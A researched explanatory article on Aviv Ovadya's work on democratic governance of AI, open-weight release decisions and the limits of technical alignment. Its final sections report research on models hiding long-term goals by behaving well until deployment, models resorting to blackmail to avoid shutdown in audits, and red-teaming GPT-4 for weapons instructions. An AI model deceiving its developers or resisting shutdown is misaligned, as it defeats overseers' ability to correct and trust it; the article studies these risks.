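# Aviv Ovadya, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI safety community

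## Ovadya's record with GovAI and AI safety researchers

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who studies how societies make decisions about new technologies, in recent years mainly artificial intelligence (AI). He founded and runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that wants governments and companies to put major questions about AI to representative groups of the public. Several of his biographies also list him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that studies advanced AI. GovAI affiliates are outside associates who usually work elsewhere.

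Ovadya came to AI from work on news and misinformation. After earning bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at MIT, he wrote software for companies including Quora and Google. When Columbia University's Tow Center profiled him, he was an independent researcher on misinformation and partisan news, and was helping the fact-checking site Snopes build a system to triage misinformation. He later became chief technologist of the Center for Social Media Responsibility at the University of Michigan, founded the Thoughtful Technology Project and, according to Tech Policy Press, held a fellowship in technology and public purpose at Harvard's Belfer Center. There he wrote *Towards Platform Democracy* (October 2021), a paper on who should set the rules for Facebook, YouTube and other platforms. Equality by Lot (2022), a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, described the paper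 as a case for using lotteries to fill the bodies that govern social networks.

That method is called sortition. Organisers draw decision-makers by lot, usually with some balancing so that the group mirrors the population. Once selected, the members take part in representative deliberation, in which they learn about a question, discuss it and then make a decision or recommendation. A citizens' assembly is one form, and specialists often call any such group a mini-public.

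AI safety researchers start from a different worry, catastrophic risk, by which they mean the risk of AI causing harm on a very large or irreversible scale, up to human extinction. Many work on technical alignment, which is research on making an AI system reliably pursue the aims or follow the principles it is given. Even if this research succeeds completely, it can leave open who picks the aims, and most of Ovadya's dealings with safety researchers concern some form of that question.

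### GovAI and the affiliation

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016. According to GovAI, it became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, with Ben Garfinkel as director. Its stated aim is to help decision-makers in government and industry through the transition to a world with advanced AI, which it does through research and fellowships that train people for the field. Its research includes competition between the United States and China, how AI companies should decide what to deploy, which future AI capabilities would change the risk of cyber or biological attack, and what regulation of the most advanced systems would cost and achieve. Public deliberation is not among the eight research areas GovAI lists. GovAI mostly advises existing decision-makers, whereas Ovadya asks who else should take part in the decisions.

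GovAI also had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), its largest funder to date was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in the movement. Its fiscal sponsor, the charity that served as its legal home, was Effective Ventures, which it planned to leave during 2024. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023. Its affiliates in those years were therefore associated with effective altruists, whatever they thought of them, and Ovadya had views on that association.

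The best-dated evidence of Ovadya's affiliation with GovAI is from October 2023. The Journal of Democracy's biography of him, which accompanied his essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, names GovAI alongside two Harvard groups and newDemocracy, where he was a research fellow. DemocracyNext's biography gives the same affiliation and describes his foundation as "soon to be launched", so it probably dates from about the same time. An undated biography from the Knight-Georgetown Institute also lists him as affiliated with GovAI. The same page includes a report on recommendation algorithms that he co-wrote, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center dates to March 2025. This doesn't establish that the affiliation lasted until then, because institutes often add new publications to a page without revising the biography.

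Ovadya was a GovAI affiliate in October 2023, but GovAI's *Team* page no longer lists him. A version with a 2026 copyright notice lists 24 affiliates and two adjunct fellows without him, and a second version from the same year, with a small change to the staff list, also omits him. These omissions do not show when or why the affiliation ended, or whether it did, and none of his biographies says when it began. Short lists of affiliations can be incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia's biography of Ovadya, for example, mentions Harvard and Cambridge but not GovAI.

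Ovadya co-wrote GovAI's 2023 report on the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable AI models, one of three pieces of research that GovAI highlighted for the period. His co-authors included Garfinkel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now sits on GovAI's board. Ovadya is listed sixteenth of 22 authors, so his authorship is better evidence of contact and broad agreement than of how much of the argument was his.

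### Cambridge and OpenAI

Ó hÉigeartaigh also directs a programme at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge University institute where Ovadya has been a visiting researcher. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the post without dates. Ovadya's closest collaborator from this circle was Jess Whittlestone, now a senior adviser on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and, unlike Ovadya, a listed GovAI affiliate. In 2019 they wrote two papers on how researchers should publish work that other people could misuse. One concerned the tension between openness and prudence in AI research, and the other concerned synthetic media, meaning machine-generated or machine-altered images, audio, video or text. The papers came two years before Ovadya's platform democracy paper and four years before the GovAI report, which addressed a similar question about whole models.

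The earliest dated evidence of Ovadya's link with OpenAI is an interview he gave to the radio programme Marketplace on 29 March 2023, within weeks of the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is also an affiliate, lists the interview under the headline "GPT-4 needs more robust testing, 'red team' member says". AI companies often recruit a red team to make a model misbehave before its release, so that they can find its weaknesses first. The headline indicates that Ovadya helped test GPT-4 and was dissatisfied with the testing, but not which dangers he looked for or what he found. Two days after the interview, the New York Times carried his comments on the need for international regulation of AI.

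He also advised OpenAI on public participation. DemocracyNext describes him as "formally or informally advising efforts at Meta, Twitter, and OpenAI" to build and pilot deliberative governance, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute credits him with supporting pilots at Meta and OpenAI. Neither organisation specifies which part of this work was formal, but their descriptions show that he advised OpenAI as an authority on deliberation more than on alignment.

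### What he told effective altruists

Ovadya's most candid remarks about the safety community are on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In his post *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, he asks whether alignment research can succeed unless institutions change too. In a separate comment, after another user had mentioned him, he said that he had not been very active in the community and did not find identities, "EA or otherwise", particularly useful to his work. But he also said that he definitely fitted all of the Centre for Effective Altruism's definitions of an effective altruist, and that he used the movement's standard test for choosing problems, which weighs how important, tractable and neglected each one is.

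Ovadya accepted effective altruism's method but kept his distance from the label. He thought the movement had "potential cultural gaps given its seemingly technocratic focus", and that its name could put people off because it sounded intellectual and elitist. He called the technocratic part a useful component of something larger, and suggested a broader identity built around wisdom and doing good. This would include effective altruism and also welcome people who share its ideals but not the temperament of most of its members. He hoped such an identity might even cut across national and ethnic divisions in places of conflict. He made the suggestion in a thread about art and writing, where he also mentioned that he was looking for graphic designers who could convey complex ideas to sceptical audiences.

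In other comments, Ovadya tried to apply deliberation directly to alignment. One exchange was about recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on YouTube or Netflix. Another writer had argued that these systems are already aligned in a basic sense, since people would surely prefer their recommendations to a random selection. Ovadya called that a very low bar and wanted to work out what a much higher one would look like. He suggested putting the question to a mini-public. He wrote that this might not produce something engineers could measure straight away, but it might draw out the values needed to define an objective function, the mathematical quantity that a system is built to maximise. The claim is modest and fits a gap in technical alignment rather well, since a representative group would help decide what engineers should optimise for.

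Elsewhere on the forum, he asked which readings were most useful on how partial global governance could come about in the few areas that most need it. He was exploring ways to govern technology companies that operate almost worldwide, deal closely with states and fund a large share of AI research. He considered the problem particularly relevant to existential risk, the threat of extinction or permanent collapse, and gave sortition as one of several approaches.

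Two funding proposals turned these ideas into projects. *Global Mini-public on AI Policy and Cooperation* calls for an organisation to hold regular global mini-publics, for example every year, that would make recommendations on AI policy and cooperation. Ovadya wanted leading academic journals as partners, and potentially the United Nations, large companies and research institutions. He pointed to two precedents, a global citizens' assembly on gene editing and another on climate, and described both as essentially pilots held back by lack of money. He wanted a permanent assembly, which, unlike a single event, could return to a question as the technology changed.

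The other proposal, *Platform Democracy Institutions*, calls for new organisations to advocate, test, measure, certify and scale deliberative processes for platforms. Ovadya argued that chief executives now make decisions about how billions of people communicate, under heavy pressure from partisan and authoritarian governments. He wrote that deliberative processes had proved surprisingly effective on hard questions such as nuclear power in South Korea and abortion in Ireland, and could give a platform's policies an independent "people's mandate". He expected some platforms to welcome this, because making such decisions themselves exposes them to retaliation from governments. He said several were already investing seriously in the idea, but they needed neutral outside organisations to work with, and the relevant nonprofits were too stretched to do much. He was especially keen to extend the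 approach to the AI systems that powerful corporations build and deploy. His two examples are better evidence that deliberation works on hard questions than that it could give a platform's policies a mandate, since in South Korea and Ireland a state stood ready to act on the outcome, while a company would first have to agree to be bound.

The global mini-public proposal was an entry in a competition that the Future Fund (2022) ran on the forum. The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the FTX Foundation, with the aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects, and it offered $5,000 for each project idea it liked enough to add to its website, with entries due by 7 March 2022. The platform proposal has the same layout and carries the same four subject labels, so it was very probably an entry too. Neither won. The Future Fund received close to 1,000 submissions, chose six winners and gave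 $1,000 each to 15 honourable mentions, and Ovadya's name is not among them. (It withheld one winner's name, but that entry was for a translation service.)

The choices give some idea of what a large safety-minded funder found attractive at the time. Two of the six winning ideas were about supplying data for alignment research. None of the 21 ideas proposed public deliberation, although one honourable mention, for a whistleblowing scheme, was about holding AI developers and governments to account. The judges said that they preferred concrete projects and that most of the ideas they liked were already familiar to them. With so many entries, a good proposal could easily lose, so the results don't show that the judges considered democratic governance and rejected it.

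Ovadya mentions in passing that he once gave a talk to an effective altruism community, and that he found the discussion of his work while searching the forum for that talk. He doesn't give the talk's title, date or host.

### The AI & Democracy Foundation

The AI & Democracy Foundation, which Ovadya went on to build, resembles the organisations he had asked others to fund. Its launch date is unclear, partly because the foundation is legally older than its name. The Journal of Democracy called him a founder of it in October 2023, while DemocracyNext was still describing the launch as in the future. The Org, a directory of company staff and a weaker source, lists him as chief executive from March 2024. According to the foundation's *About* page, it is the operating name of Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, a California nonprofit, which appears to be the venture Ovadya had founded earlier under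 almost the same name. He is one of four board members and heads a team of eleven.

The AI & Democracy Foundation argues that AI requires rapid decisions, but that politicians and companies have structural reasons not to make them, partly because the right decision may require giving up the chance of immense power. It therefore wants trustworthy democratic processes with real authority to be available when such decisions come up. It favours representative deliberation because a randomly chosen group has no office or market share to protect. In his 2023 essay, which the foundation republished, Ovadya presents such deliberation as one of four innovations that would let democracies act at the speed and scale AI requires, but adds that none of them is in itself a solution to the challenges of AI.

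The foundation divides its work into strategy, increasing the supply of good democratic processes, and creating demand for them among people in power. Its team says it has designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberative processes for governments and public utilities, and supported democratic pilots at several leading AI companies. The dangers the foundation puts first are the decay of democracy and liberty, extreme concentration of power, and chaotic destabilisation. That list does not include an AI system escaping human control, the danger that occupies many alignment researchers, although Ovadya's forum comments show that he has it in mind.

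The foundation does have one firm connection to technical safety work, through *Safeguarded AI*. This £59 million programme is run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. It aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers write a formal model of the part of the world where the system acts and a specification of acceptable outcomes. Software then checks a proof that the system stays within the specification, so long as the model is accurate. If the system runs an electricity grid, a proof might establish that power cuts will stay below some limit, but it cannot determine what the limit should be or whether a hospital should come before a factory.

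ARIA is paying six teams to connect this machinery with social values, law and governance. Ovadya leads one of them, titled "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure". Cullen O'Keefe, a current GovAI affiliate, leads another, on AI that follows the law, and a third is studying how to combine people's differing safety preferences mathematically. The AI & Democracy Foundation says its part of the work is to design and coordinate deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications, and to develop ways to build democratic accountability into the governance of AI companies. ARIA's listing shows funding and a plan but no results. Still, this is the clearest case of a technical safety programme needing Ovadya's approach for its own work.

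## Ovadya's case for democratic decisions about catastrophic risk

Ovadya made this case in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, a 2023 essay republished by the AI & Democracy Foundation. He starts from the claim that democracies and the international order rest on assumptions that AI is breaking as machines learn to imitate what people do and produce. His examples include deepfakes in elections and AI-assisted biological attacks by small groups. He sees two ways the current course could go badly.

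On one path, which Ovadya calls autocratic centralisation, a few powerful companies or authoritarian states alone control extraordinarily powerful AI. On the other, ungovernable decentralisation, everyone has unrestricted access to such systems, and some people use them to do massive, irreversible harm. The obvious remedy for each problem makes the other worse. Restricting access to keep a system from terrorists gives more power to those who control it, while releasing it to everyone to weaken the companies also gives it to terrorists.

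Ovadya's third path combines "democratic centralization and democratic decentralization". He doesn't define either term, but he seems to mean that the public would decide which systems stay under the control of a few people or organizations and which spread more widely. The public would need a way to make these decisions quickly and across borders, and he thinks the institutions for this mostly still need to be built.

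Ovadya's plan centres on representative deliberation. Between 40 and 800 people, chosen by lottery and paid for their time, would often spend 40 hours or more with experts, interested parties and each other. AI tools would translate, summarise and help run the discussions, so that one process could span many languages. Independent bodies would organise these deliberations for governments and companies, and companies would submit some of their own policies to the process. Ovadya admits that selection by lottery is still difficult in some regions and that AI is advancing far faster than the field of democratic innovation. He was exploring a dedicated fund to speed up work in that field.

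The two bad paths are extremes, with many options between them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI report that Ovadya co-wrote, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) call the choice between fully open and fully closed models a false dichotomy. A developer can let people use a model on its own servers, give copies to vetted researchers, or release it in stages and watch what users do with it. Governments can also act without new institutions. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of a published model, though only at the right chokepoints. The two paths can also occur together. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced models that anyone can download trail the best proprietary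 ones by only several months, so a few companies can lead while nearly everyone else has models that are nearly as good.

The fork therefore doesn't prove that only new democratic institutions can avert disaster. But somebody still has to choose among the middle options, and now it is often a company. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that action by elected governments is crucial but insufficient, because companies are closer to the relevant facts and can decide faster, politicians may want to entrench their own power, and the risks cross borders. The point about borders is the strongest. The point about speed is weaker, since a company that decides faster than a regulator may lose that advantage once it has to wait for an assembly.

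### Choosing principles and making global agreements

Ovadya applies the argument first to alignment, which he divides into an engineering problem and a problem of choice. Engineers have to make a system follow its principles, including unwritten common-sense ones. Someone also has to choose the principles and decide how to weigh them against each other. Users can make some of these choices, but every system has default values, and limits on severely harmful uses may have to apply to everyone.

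He suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Google, or a group of such companies, could convene a representative deliberation every quarter to update the principles its AI follows. An outside organisation would run it to limit the company's influence. Ovadya connects this to catastrophic risk because he thinks companies and governments with different values are racing to ensure that the most powerful systems carry their own, and that safeguards are likely to suffer as a result. A broadly acceptable way to settle those differences would remove one motive for racing, though commercial and military motives would remain.

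Ovadya's example of a global agreement is a rule that developers must train AI systems not to support the development of chemical or biological weapons. He would reserve such agreements for matters that significantly affect everyone. Even this rule is less effective for open-weight models, whose weights (trained parameters) are published so that anyone can run or alter them. People can retrain these models to remove their safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release, so a single actor could irreversibly affect the whole planet. When he announced the essay in the Journal of Democracy, Ovadya gave the public release of open AI models as his example of an irreversible decision. He proposes that the United Nations or a similar convener put questions about biosecurity to representative deliberations, as a complement to ordinary diplomacy.

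Ovadya concedes that getting autocracies to take part would be a challenge, but argues that China might be willing, because deliberations don't directly threaten its leaders so long as they control how the proceedings and results are broadcast at home. Parts of China have run deliberations before, and Chinese citizens joined a global pilot on climate. This is a reasonable case that China might let its citizens take part, but a government that does so hasn't agreed to obey the result. Letting leaders control the broadcasts would also weaken the decision's democratic legitimacy, the standing it has because those affected had a fair part in it. Ovadya's own account of that legitimacy relies partly on the wider public following the deliberation through the media.

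Landemore, a political theorist, gives a more developed answer in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). She proposes a global constitution for AI, drafted through mass consultation and then citizens' assemblies. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court can enforce it. States that refused the constitution could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. She accepts that it would not bind states as a treaty does, and that many signatories violate the declaration daily.

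A global mandate of this weaker kind seems possible. It would give willing states something to coordinate around and make it harder for others to refuse. If one defector is enough to cause the harm, for example by publishing a model that helps people make pathogens, the mandate could lower the odds of disaster but would not come close to ruling it out.

### Why access is not public control

AI companies often say they are democratising AI when they mean that they are giving more people access to it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings of the word:

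- Democratising *use* makes it easier for many people to use AI.
- Democratising *development* helps more people to design and build it.
- Democratising *profits* spreads the money that AI companies make.
- Democratising *governance* gives the people affected more influence over how others use, build and share AI.

Elizabeth Seger, then at GovAI, conceived most of the ideas, and Ovadya drafted most of the part on methods for democratising governance.

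These aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs is very useful to a fairly small group of researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins. If the public wants the tool restricted, democratic governance requires limits on its use and development. A designated laboratory could still run the tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance precedence. In their view, wide access has no democratic value of its own and is desirable only when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

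The best example Seger and her co-authors give is Stability AI, which released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world. But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made the decision for everyone. The researchers observe that Mostaque was not addressing how such a decision should be made, or by whom.

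The GovAI report on open-sourcing applies this distinction to the most capable models. Seger and colleagues submitted it on 29 September 2023, two weeks before Ovadya announced his essay. They found that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, but concluded that developers should hold back some future models, at least until safeguards have improved and society is better prepared for the dangers. They didn't claim that any existing model was already too dangerous to publish. They also stated that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim in the report.

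They argue that publishing a model differs from publishing ordinary software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix its faults. With a published model, attackers can disable the safeguards and train in new abilities. Flaws take a lot of work to find and are often hard to fix, and nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy install the fix. They also doubt that open release does much to spread power, because few outsiders have the computing power or data to compete at the frontier, and the original developer can add outsiders' improvements to its own products.

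The report divides responsibility among several groups. It says developers should assess the risks before release, including what others could turn the model into with further training. Standards bodies and open-source communities should work out which components are safe to share. Governments should enforce the rules through liability, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough, because developers may not comply voluntarily. The report also discusses public deliberation as a way to spread influence over release decisions, along with a more unusual device, a "golden share" that outvotes all others and belongs to a trust, whose governing committee could be a random sample of the public. These passages resemble Ovadya's other work, but the report doesn't say who wrote them. It supports his view that companies shouldn't decide alone, but doesn't go as far as leaving the decision to a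 citizens' assembly.

### When a decision should be democratic

Ovadya and colleagues also call democracy an "asymmetric enabler", meaning that wider use of democratic processes would, on the margin, help good actors more than bad ones. They are thinking of races between AI developers or states. A company that would like to slow down but distrusts its rivals could use a public process to signal benign intentions, find common ground and guarantee how it will make later decisions. If a company ignored the public's conclusions, everyone could see how its actions differed from what people wanted.

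This is plausible, but they present it as a belief and offer no cases or measurements to support it. Bad actors can imitate good ones. A company could hold a consultation on a question of its choosing, adopt the answers it likes and take the credit. The advantage to good actors therefore depends on whether outsiders can tell a real process from a fake one. Ovadya and his co-authors grade how much power an organisation actually hands over, partly to expose those that exaggerate. The advantage also depends on speed, since a careful company that waits for an assembly may fall behind a careless one. Ovadya and his co-authors reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones.

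They think individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves, and they leave open exactly which decisions should be democratic. But they see a stronger moral case for making a decision democratically when it helps or harms third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process.

### Should a company publish a dangerous model's weights?

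Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and is deciding whether to publish the weights.

Third parties would feel the effects. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing a model. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, warned about attacks by AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC had seen the increase since September. It attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell illicit access to models). The victims had no say in whether the open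 models were released.

This is limited evidence against open weights, because the NCSC grouped open models with resold access, so we can't tell from its warning how many attacks would have happened without published weights. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them no new capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk from open models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. Open weights would also benefit some third parties. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He wants more open-weight releases. Open weights have large effects on outsiders, both good and bad, which is a reason to consult them but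 doesn't settle what they should choose.

Those outsiders, such as hospitals, can't opt out of a world where the weights are no longer private. A hospital can protect itself to some extent, since the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the hospital would then be paying for protection because of a decision the company made.

It is harder to say whether the stakes justify the burden. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. But running the largest models takes resources and expertise,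 so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that well-resourced actors will account for most of the added danger.

One company's restraint may also change little. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In an independent evaluation described in Lawfare, it was competitive with the leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a longer lag, of about a year, on an index of general capability. If a comparable model will be available to download in a few months anyway, an assembly on this one release may not be worth holding.

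The three conditions therefore favour public decisions about a standing rule over public decisions about each model. An assembly could decide how much danger is too much, and specialists could test models against that limit. Ovadya and colleagues give safety thresholds for release as one example. The tests would have to cover what attackers could turn a model into. OpenAI tested versions of its gpt-oss models that had been fine-tuned for harm, and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. However, an American or European assembly could not bind Chinese developers, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models.

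### A risk that falls on everyone

If an assembly did consider the rule and 60% of its members voted to allow publication, the other 40% would live with the same danger. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues list acceptable levels of risk among the hard questions that democratic discussion can help with. They consider a decision legitimate if people accept it as fair and well considered, even if they disagree with it. They count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic methods, but don't say what these would forbid in a case like this.

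People cannot opt out of these risks, which is a reason to ask the public but equally a reason for the minority to object. Someone who loses a vote on taxes can try again next year, but no later vote can undo the release of a model's weights or the deaths it might cause. However, requiring everyone to agree would let anyone who prefers the default block a change, and withholding weights is also dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models could concentrate large amounts of power if their developers keep them closed. A company can now impose either risk without any vote, and a majority decision would be an improvement.

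One reasonable compromise would be to require a much larger majority to publish a model than to withhold it, or to set a limit on risk that no majority may exceed, because an assembly can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it. This still leaves the question of who gets a vote. Weights published in one country soon reach the rest, so even a unanimous national assembly would be accepting a risk on behalf of foreigners it never consulted. Only a global assembly could include them in the decision, and governments could still ignore it.

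## Whether technical alignment is enough without institutional change

A limit on risk set by an assembly would only matter if developers could build systems that stay within it and chose to do so. Most alignment research is about whether developers can build such systems, but in *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, Ovadya asked effective altruists whether developers would choose to build them. He posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum as aviv, probably in late 2022 or 2023, since he lists Stability AI among the newcomers and says that deepfakes were "now rebranded to generative AI". He suggested that technical work might also need societal alignment, his term for bringing the incentives of companies, states and other institutions into line with the public good.

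### The synthetic media precedent

Ovadya argues from his own experience of working to make AI developers aware of the risks of synthetic media and to get them to coordinate. He says this succeeded for a few years "with all the major orgs and most relevant research groups", until new organisations, including EleutherAI and Stability AI, "jumped in to fill the capability gap". He doesn't vilify them. People wanted these capabilities, and the ones that can harm people can also help them. But the capabilities spread despite the risks.

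Ovadya then asked what would stop the same thing from happening to safety measures for advanced AI. If the leading developers found a way to make their systems reliably safe, but it made those systems slower or more expensive, a newcomer could leave it out and take their customers. He doubted that developers could keep coordinating unless someone changed the deeper incentives, such as the pursuit of profit, power and attention. Societal alignment therefore "would seem to be a prerequisite" for putting technical alignment into practice, though he framed this as a question and asked whether he was missing something. He also noted that the precedent assumes the major players will join at all, which the companies behind recommender systems had not done.

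He doesn't seem to have got an answer. The comment page for aviv shows replies to several of his other remarks but none to this one.

The evidence partly supports his first premise. When Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), people were already using face-swapping tools to harass journalists and synthetic voices to commit financial crimes. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) records some restraint. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation cheaply, and many research groups working on fake video did not release their code. But the same paper calls it "astounding" how unquestioningly researchers published major advances in faking media. So even at its height, the coordination restricted code and models more than ideas, and the published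 ideas probably made it easier for newcomers to catch up.

Ovadya claims that newcomers released capabilities that others had withheld, but he doesn't say which ones, so the claim rests mostly on his word. Stability AI's public release of its image generator fits his account.

Large organisations continued to coordinate after the newcomers arrived. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review (2023) reported that ten of them, including OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC, had signed voluntary guidelines on AI-generated content. The guidelines, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), drew on four years of work with industry, civil society, the media and academics. Under them, companies should be open about what their technology can do and disclose when people might be dealing with synthetic content. According to Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media* site, the nonprofit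 would not audit or certify anyone. The agreement was about disclosure, though, which costs a company much less than keeping a popular product off the market.

The argument is most doubtful where it moves from synthetic media to AI safety. Withholding a capability deprives customers of it, whereas aligning a model often gives them a better product, since people want a system that does what they ask. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes safety and alignment as AI capabilities in their own right. If he is right, newcomers will want to copy much of the leaders' alignment work.

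David Krueger, a safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks this leaves out the safety measures that slow developers down. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he points out that people at a responsible organisation take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could make the decision in milliseconds. A developer that keeps people in the loop would be far slower. Ovadya's precedent therefore seems a good guide to measures such as slow testing, human review and delayed releases, but a poor guide to measures that also improve the product.

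### Violet teaming

Ovadya's second reason for thinking that work on the model is insufficient came from helping to test GPT-4. The testers tried, for example, to get instructions for weapons of mass destruction from the model. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, he explained that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system itself, and so does blue teaming, which repairs and defends it. But a model like GPT-4 can also damage things outside itself, such as public institutions and trust.

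Ovadya's remedy is violet teaming. Testers work out how a model could harm an institution, and then people use the same model to build that institution's defences, as far as possible before the public gets access to it.

Suppose a benefits office starts receiving thousands of fluent, false claims that people wrote with a chatbot. Each request to the chatbot might look innocent, since plenty of honest people need help describing an illness. Training the model to refuse would not fix this, because the damage comes from the volume of claims, not from any single answer. But the developer could give the office early access to the model, so staff could build a tool to spot patterns across the claims. Ovadya suggested such tools for detecting fraud and manipulation.

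*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) makes a related case for going beyond "system-centric testing of already built systems" and having the public help evaluate the harms.

Violet teaming is also a partial answer to the question in Ovadya's forum post, because it doesn't require every developer to cooperate. If a newcomer releases a similar model without safeguards, the benefits office still has its tool. The method is much less promising where attackers need to succeed only once, as with a pathogen. It also needs a company willing to share access early, and that willingness can disappear. Ovadya told Marketplace that Twitter had agreed to try a citizens' assembly but had since laid off nearly everyone he was working with.

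### The case for putting technical work first

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave a widely used definition of the technical problem on the podcast AXRP (2021). By alignment he meant intent alignment, in which an AI system is trying to do what its user wants. The definition is deliberately narrow, so an intent-aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or serve someone with terrible aims. Christiano accepted that AI could also go badly in other ways, though he thought about alignment most.

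Yet every other choice depends on the system following its instructions. If an assembly spends 40 hours agreeing on a principle and the system only appears to follow it, the assembly's decision doesn't control what the system does. The same is true of a principle chosen by a company or a parliament. And if a powerful system that doesn't follow its instructions can also resist correction, people can't try again with better institutions.

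Ovadya's own proposals run into technical problems. When he suggested using mini-publics to set the aims of recommender systems, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this could help but he had no strong reason to believe it would. A company couldn't afford to convene a panel for every recommendation, so its system would have to predict what a panel would conclude, and Shah thought it was unclear how easy that would be.

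Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in November 2025 that most current models were "pretty well aligned". But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he argued that researchers had so far faced only the easy version of the technical problem, because people could still read what a model did, recognise bad behaviour and correct it. They lose that check once a system does things too complex for them to follow.

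Hubinger was most worried about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training rewards acquiring them. Enough such training could produce a system with lasting goals of its own, and the system would then have a reason to protect those goals by behaving well until its developers deploy it. Once it behaved well, further training would reward that behaviour without changing the goals underneath. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and almost two years later he still considered it the most concerning, largely because developers had not yet done much of the training that would test it.

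His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, Leike reports that automated audits found large improvements within six months. In these audits, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. One serious problem was that models took harmful actions, such as blackmail, to avoid being shut down. Simple additions to the training data had cut this to essentially zero. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He agrees with Hubinger that researchers were working "on easy mode". His team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that lack a clear right answer, and had made little progress.

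Leike also worries that as AI does more and more AI research, progress could speed up so much that little time remains to align far more capable systems. Hubinger warns that developers might not have the time they need if they are "locked in a race". There were also few people to do the work, at least when the field was smaller. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in 2023, at a company of about 400.

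Some researchers have since become less worried. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple is a programme director at ARIA, the agency that funds Ovadya's work on safety specifications. In January 2026, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The Transformer article, however, says some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

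This is a strong case for doing technical work now, but a weaker one for doing it before institutional change. Alignment is necessary because no choice of values matters without it, but institutional change may be necessary too. The order matters because there is a deadline, which depends heavily on how hard companies and states compete, and that is Ovadya's subject. Slowing that competition would give Hubinger and Leike more time.

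Leike also mentions in a footnote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. As developers get better at controlling how a model behaves, it matters more who controls it.

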